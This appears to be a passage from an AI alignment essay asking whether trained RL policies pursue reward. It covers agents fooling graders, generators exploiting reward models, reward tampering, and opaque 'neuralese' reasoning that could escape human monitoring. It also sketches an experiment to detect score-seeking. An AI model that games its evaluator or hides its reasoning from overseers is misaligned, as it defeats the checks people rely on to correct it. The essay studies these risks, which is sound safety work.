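Turner has separately warned against building agents whose goal is a high rating from a grader. Suppose designers want such an agent to make diamonds, and a grader rates its plans by how many diamonds they seem to produce. A plan that fools the grader would fully meet this agent's goal, but it would be a failure for an agent that wanted diamonds. Turner adds that searching every possible plan for the best-rated one wastes effort, because the designers must then protect the grader from the search they set up. A wiser agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

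DaemonicSigil found this advice unhelpful, since anyone who could tell which plans to leave out would already be halfway to solving alignment. Limited computing power also removes good plans, not just bad ones. This is a fair objection to relying on an agent's limits for safety, but it doesn't show that an ordinary trained actor searches for plans that exploit its critic's errors.

In DDPG, the training algorithm searches for actions that the critic rates highly. The trained actor may simply output a torque, without searching for high ratings itself. This difference matters for predicting how the actor will behave in new situations, but it matters less for the damage done in training. For example, an image generator that has learned to oversaturate every picture has exploited its reward model, whether or not it pursues any goal.

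cfoster0 described drawing 10,000 pictures from a generative model and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest, and expected them to show real faces. DaemonicSigil agreed that passing the gradient of a flawed utility function into a generator would produce adversarial examples, while choosing one of 10,000 samples applies only limited pressure, about as much as 13 yes-or-no choices. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments suggest that even limited pressure can be too much.

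### Hubinger's proposal to show the network its reward

Some researchers have wanted a policy to pursue its reward function. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked in *What are some non purely sampling ways to do deep RL* how training could make fuller use of a reward function that engineers already know. Suppose two reward functions, r and r′, give the same scores throughout training but differ elsewhere. A model trained only on those scores can't determine which function its designers meant, even if it is trying to do the right thing.

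One of Hubinger's suggestions, credited to Nevan Wichers, is to put a differentiable copy of the reward function inside the network during training. The network could evaluate the copy on any input and, if the reward is smooth, compute its gradient. Another suggestion is to plan with a learned model of the environment but supply the true reward function explicitly.

In the robot arm example, slopes alone would reduce the ambiguity but not always remove it. Let r(u) = −(u − 3)² and r′(u) = r(u) + sin(πu), and suppose training uses only torques of 1 and 2. The two functions agree at both torques, but at a torque of 2 the slope of r is 2 and the slope of r′ is about 5.1. Pathwise training on the correct function would therefore use information that the scores leave out. But if r′ differed from r only above 2.5, the slopes would also match at 1 and 2, and only a query about a higher torque could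 distinguish the functions. A copy inside the network offers more than a pathwise update because it could answer such a query.

The proposal assumes that the reward function is known and correct. If a learned reward model replaced it, the network could query that model's errors as easily as its correct judgements. Access to a copy of the reward function also wouldn't force the network to adopt the reward as its goal, since training might find a policy that ignores the copy. Turner instead recommends giving up the search for objectives that are safe to maximize and asking which habits of thought each reward builds.

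### gwern's objection

The writer gwern argues that the claim doesn't hold even for PPO and REINFORCE, the algorithms Turner limits it to, because a simple outer training algorithm can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated one.

gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which pays. REINFORCE trains a network with no memory until it always pulls the left lever. If the levers then swap places, the network keeps pulling left, because it has learned an action and nothing about reward. Now suppose REINFORCE trains a network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input and experiences many such swaps. After a new swap, it fails a few times and then changes levers, although its weights are frozen.

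Such a network behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that the levers have just been swapped is 1 in 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it. Four failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 256, which still leaves it less likely than not. A fifth failure brings the factor to 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not, so the network should change levers.

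REINFORCE contains no model of the levers, yet it has trained a network that behaves as if it had one. gwern concludes that we can't infer from the training algorithm alone that the trained policy doesn't optimize reward. Engineers can also do the reverse and distil a compute-heavy planner into a simple rule that doesn't plan.

This is a sound objection to any guarantee based on the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is the usual result. In the lever task, getting reward is the whole task, so the network never faces Turner's choice between reward and a completed task. The objection also isn't specific to pathwise updates. SAC could train a network with memory to adapt in the same way, but so can REINFORCE.

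### Is backpropagation through reasoning safer?

A 2026 LessWrong exchange about "neuralese", or reasoning in vectors instead of words, raised the issue again for language models. Like the soft tokens described earlier, such reasoning can be fully differentiable, as *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* explains.

The post that began the exchange argued that neuralese might be safer in one respect, because developers could avoid using a reward model that the policy can learn to exploit. They train reward models for tasks such as writing jokes, where no program can check the answer. With neuralese, they could instead collect good answers written by people, let the model reason before answering, and backpropagate the ordinary prediction loss through all of its reasoning.

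A commenter, williawa, replied that policy gradients can train reasoning in words for much the same objective. Let x be the question, c the sampled reasoning and y the answer that a person wrote. If the reward is the log-probability of y, the gradient is

E[log p(y|x, c) ∇log p(c|x) + ∇log p(y|x, c)]

The left-hand term weights the reasoning by how well it predicts the answer, and the right-hand term is ordinary supervised training. This method has no reward model either. The safety benefit therefore comes from using fixed answers, not from the pathwise gradient.

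Another commenter concluded that if two methods minimize the same loss, one can be safer only because it tends to find different solutions, and that the post had given no reason to think backpropagation finds more benign ones. The post's author replied with an argument about data requirements and incentives, saying that policy gradients would probably need far more data, so in practice developers would fall back on reward models.

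The author also acknowledged that training would discourage the model from choosing an idea and developing it, which is much of what reasoning is for. Suppose 1,000 jokes would be equally good answers and the dataset contains one of them at random. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the model settles on one joke while reasoning and gives it 99%, the average loss rises to about 11.5.

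Neuralese would also remove the written reasoning that people can monitor. This concern became more prominent in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Any benefit from avoiding a reward model has to be weighed against the loss of reasoning that people can monitor.

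### How to test whether the gradient changes the goal

An experiment could use a learned evaluator with two known errors. In a simulated workshop, the evaluator would overrate blue diamonds, which are common in its training data, and diamonds mounted at a steep angle, which never appear in that data. Researchers would freeze the evaluator and train copies of the same policy in three ways. The first would follow the gradient of the evaluator's score, the second would weight updates by that score, and the third would weight updates by measured reward. Researchers would then compare policies from the first two methods when the evaluator gives them the same score.

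A test of what the policies represent would train a small network to predict the evaluator's score for many possible actions from each policy's internal activity. As a control, another network would learn to imitate the pathwise policy's actions without access to the evaluator. If the pathwise policy's activity predicted the scores better than the control's did, especially for steep angles, the gradient would have given the policy more information about the evaluator than its behaviour reveals.

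A bucket of blue paint wouldn't be enough to test what the policies pursue, because a policy that had come to favour blue would use the paint, and so would one that pursued a high score. The experiment would also need a display showing which colour currently earns extra points, and that colour would have to change between training episodes. After training, the researchers would freeze the policies and introduce a colour that had never earned extra points before. A policy that pursues the score should switch to the new colour.

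As gwern's example suggests, training with a changing rule could itself produce score-seeking, whichever gradient the researchers use, so the useful result would be the difference in score-seeking between the groups. A further test would offer Turner's choice, with a button that raises the displayed score but makes no diamonds.

No one appears to have run this comparison. The studies that compared pathwise and score-function training measured image quality, not what the policies represented or pursued. The Anthropic experiment that Turner cites tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward, but did not include pathwise training. For models that reason in vectors, the noisy soft tokens of Butt and colleagues would be a good starting point, because the same model could be trained with either gradient.
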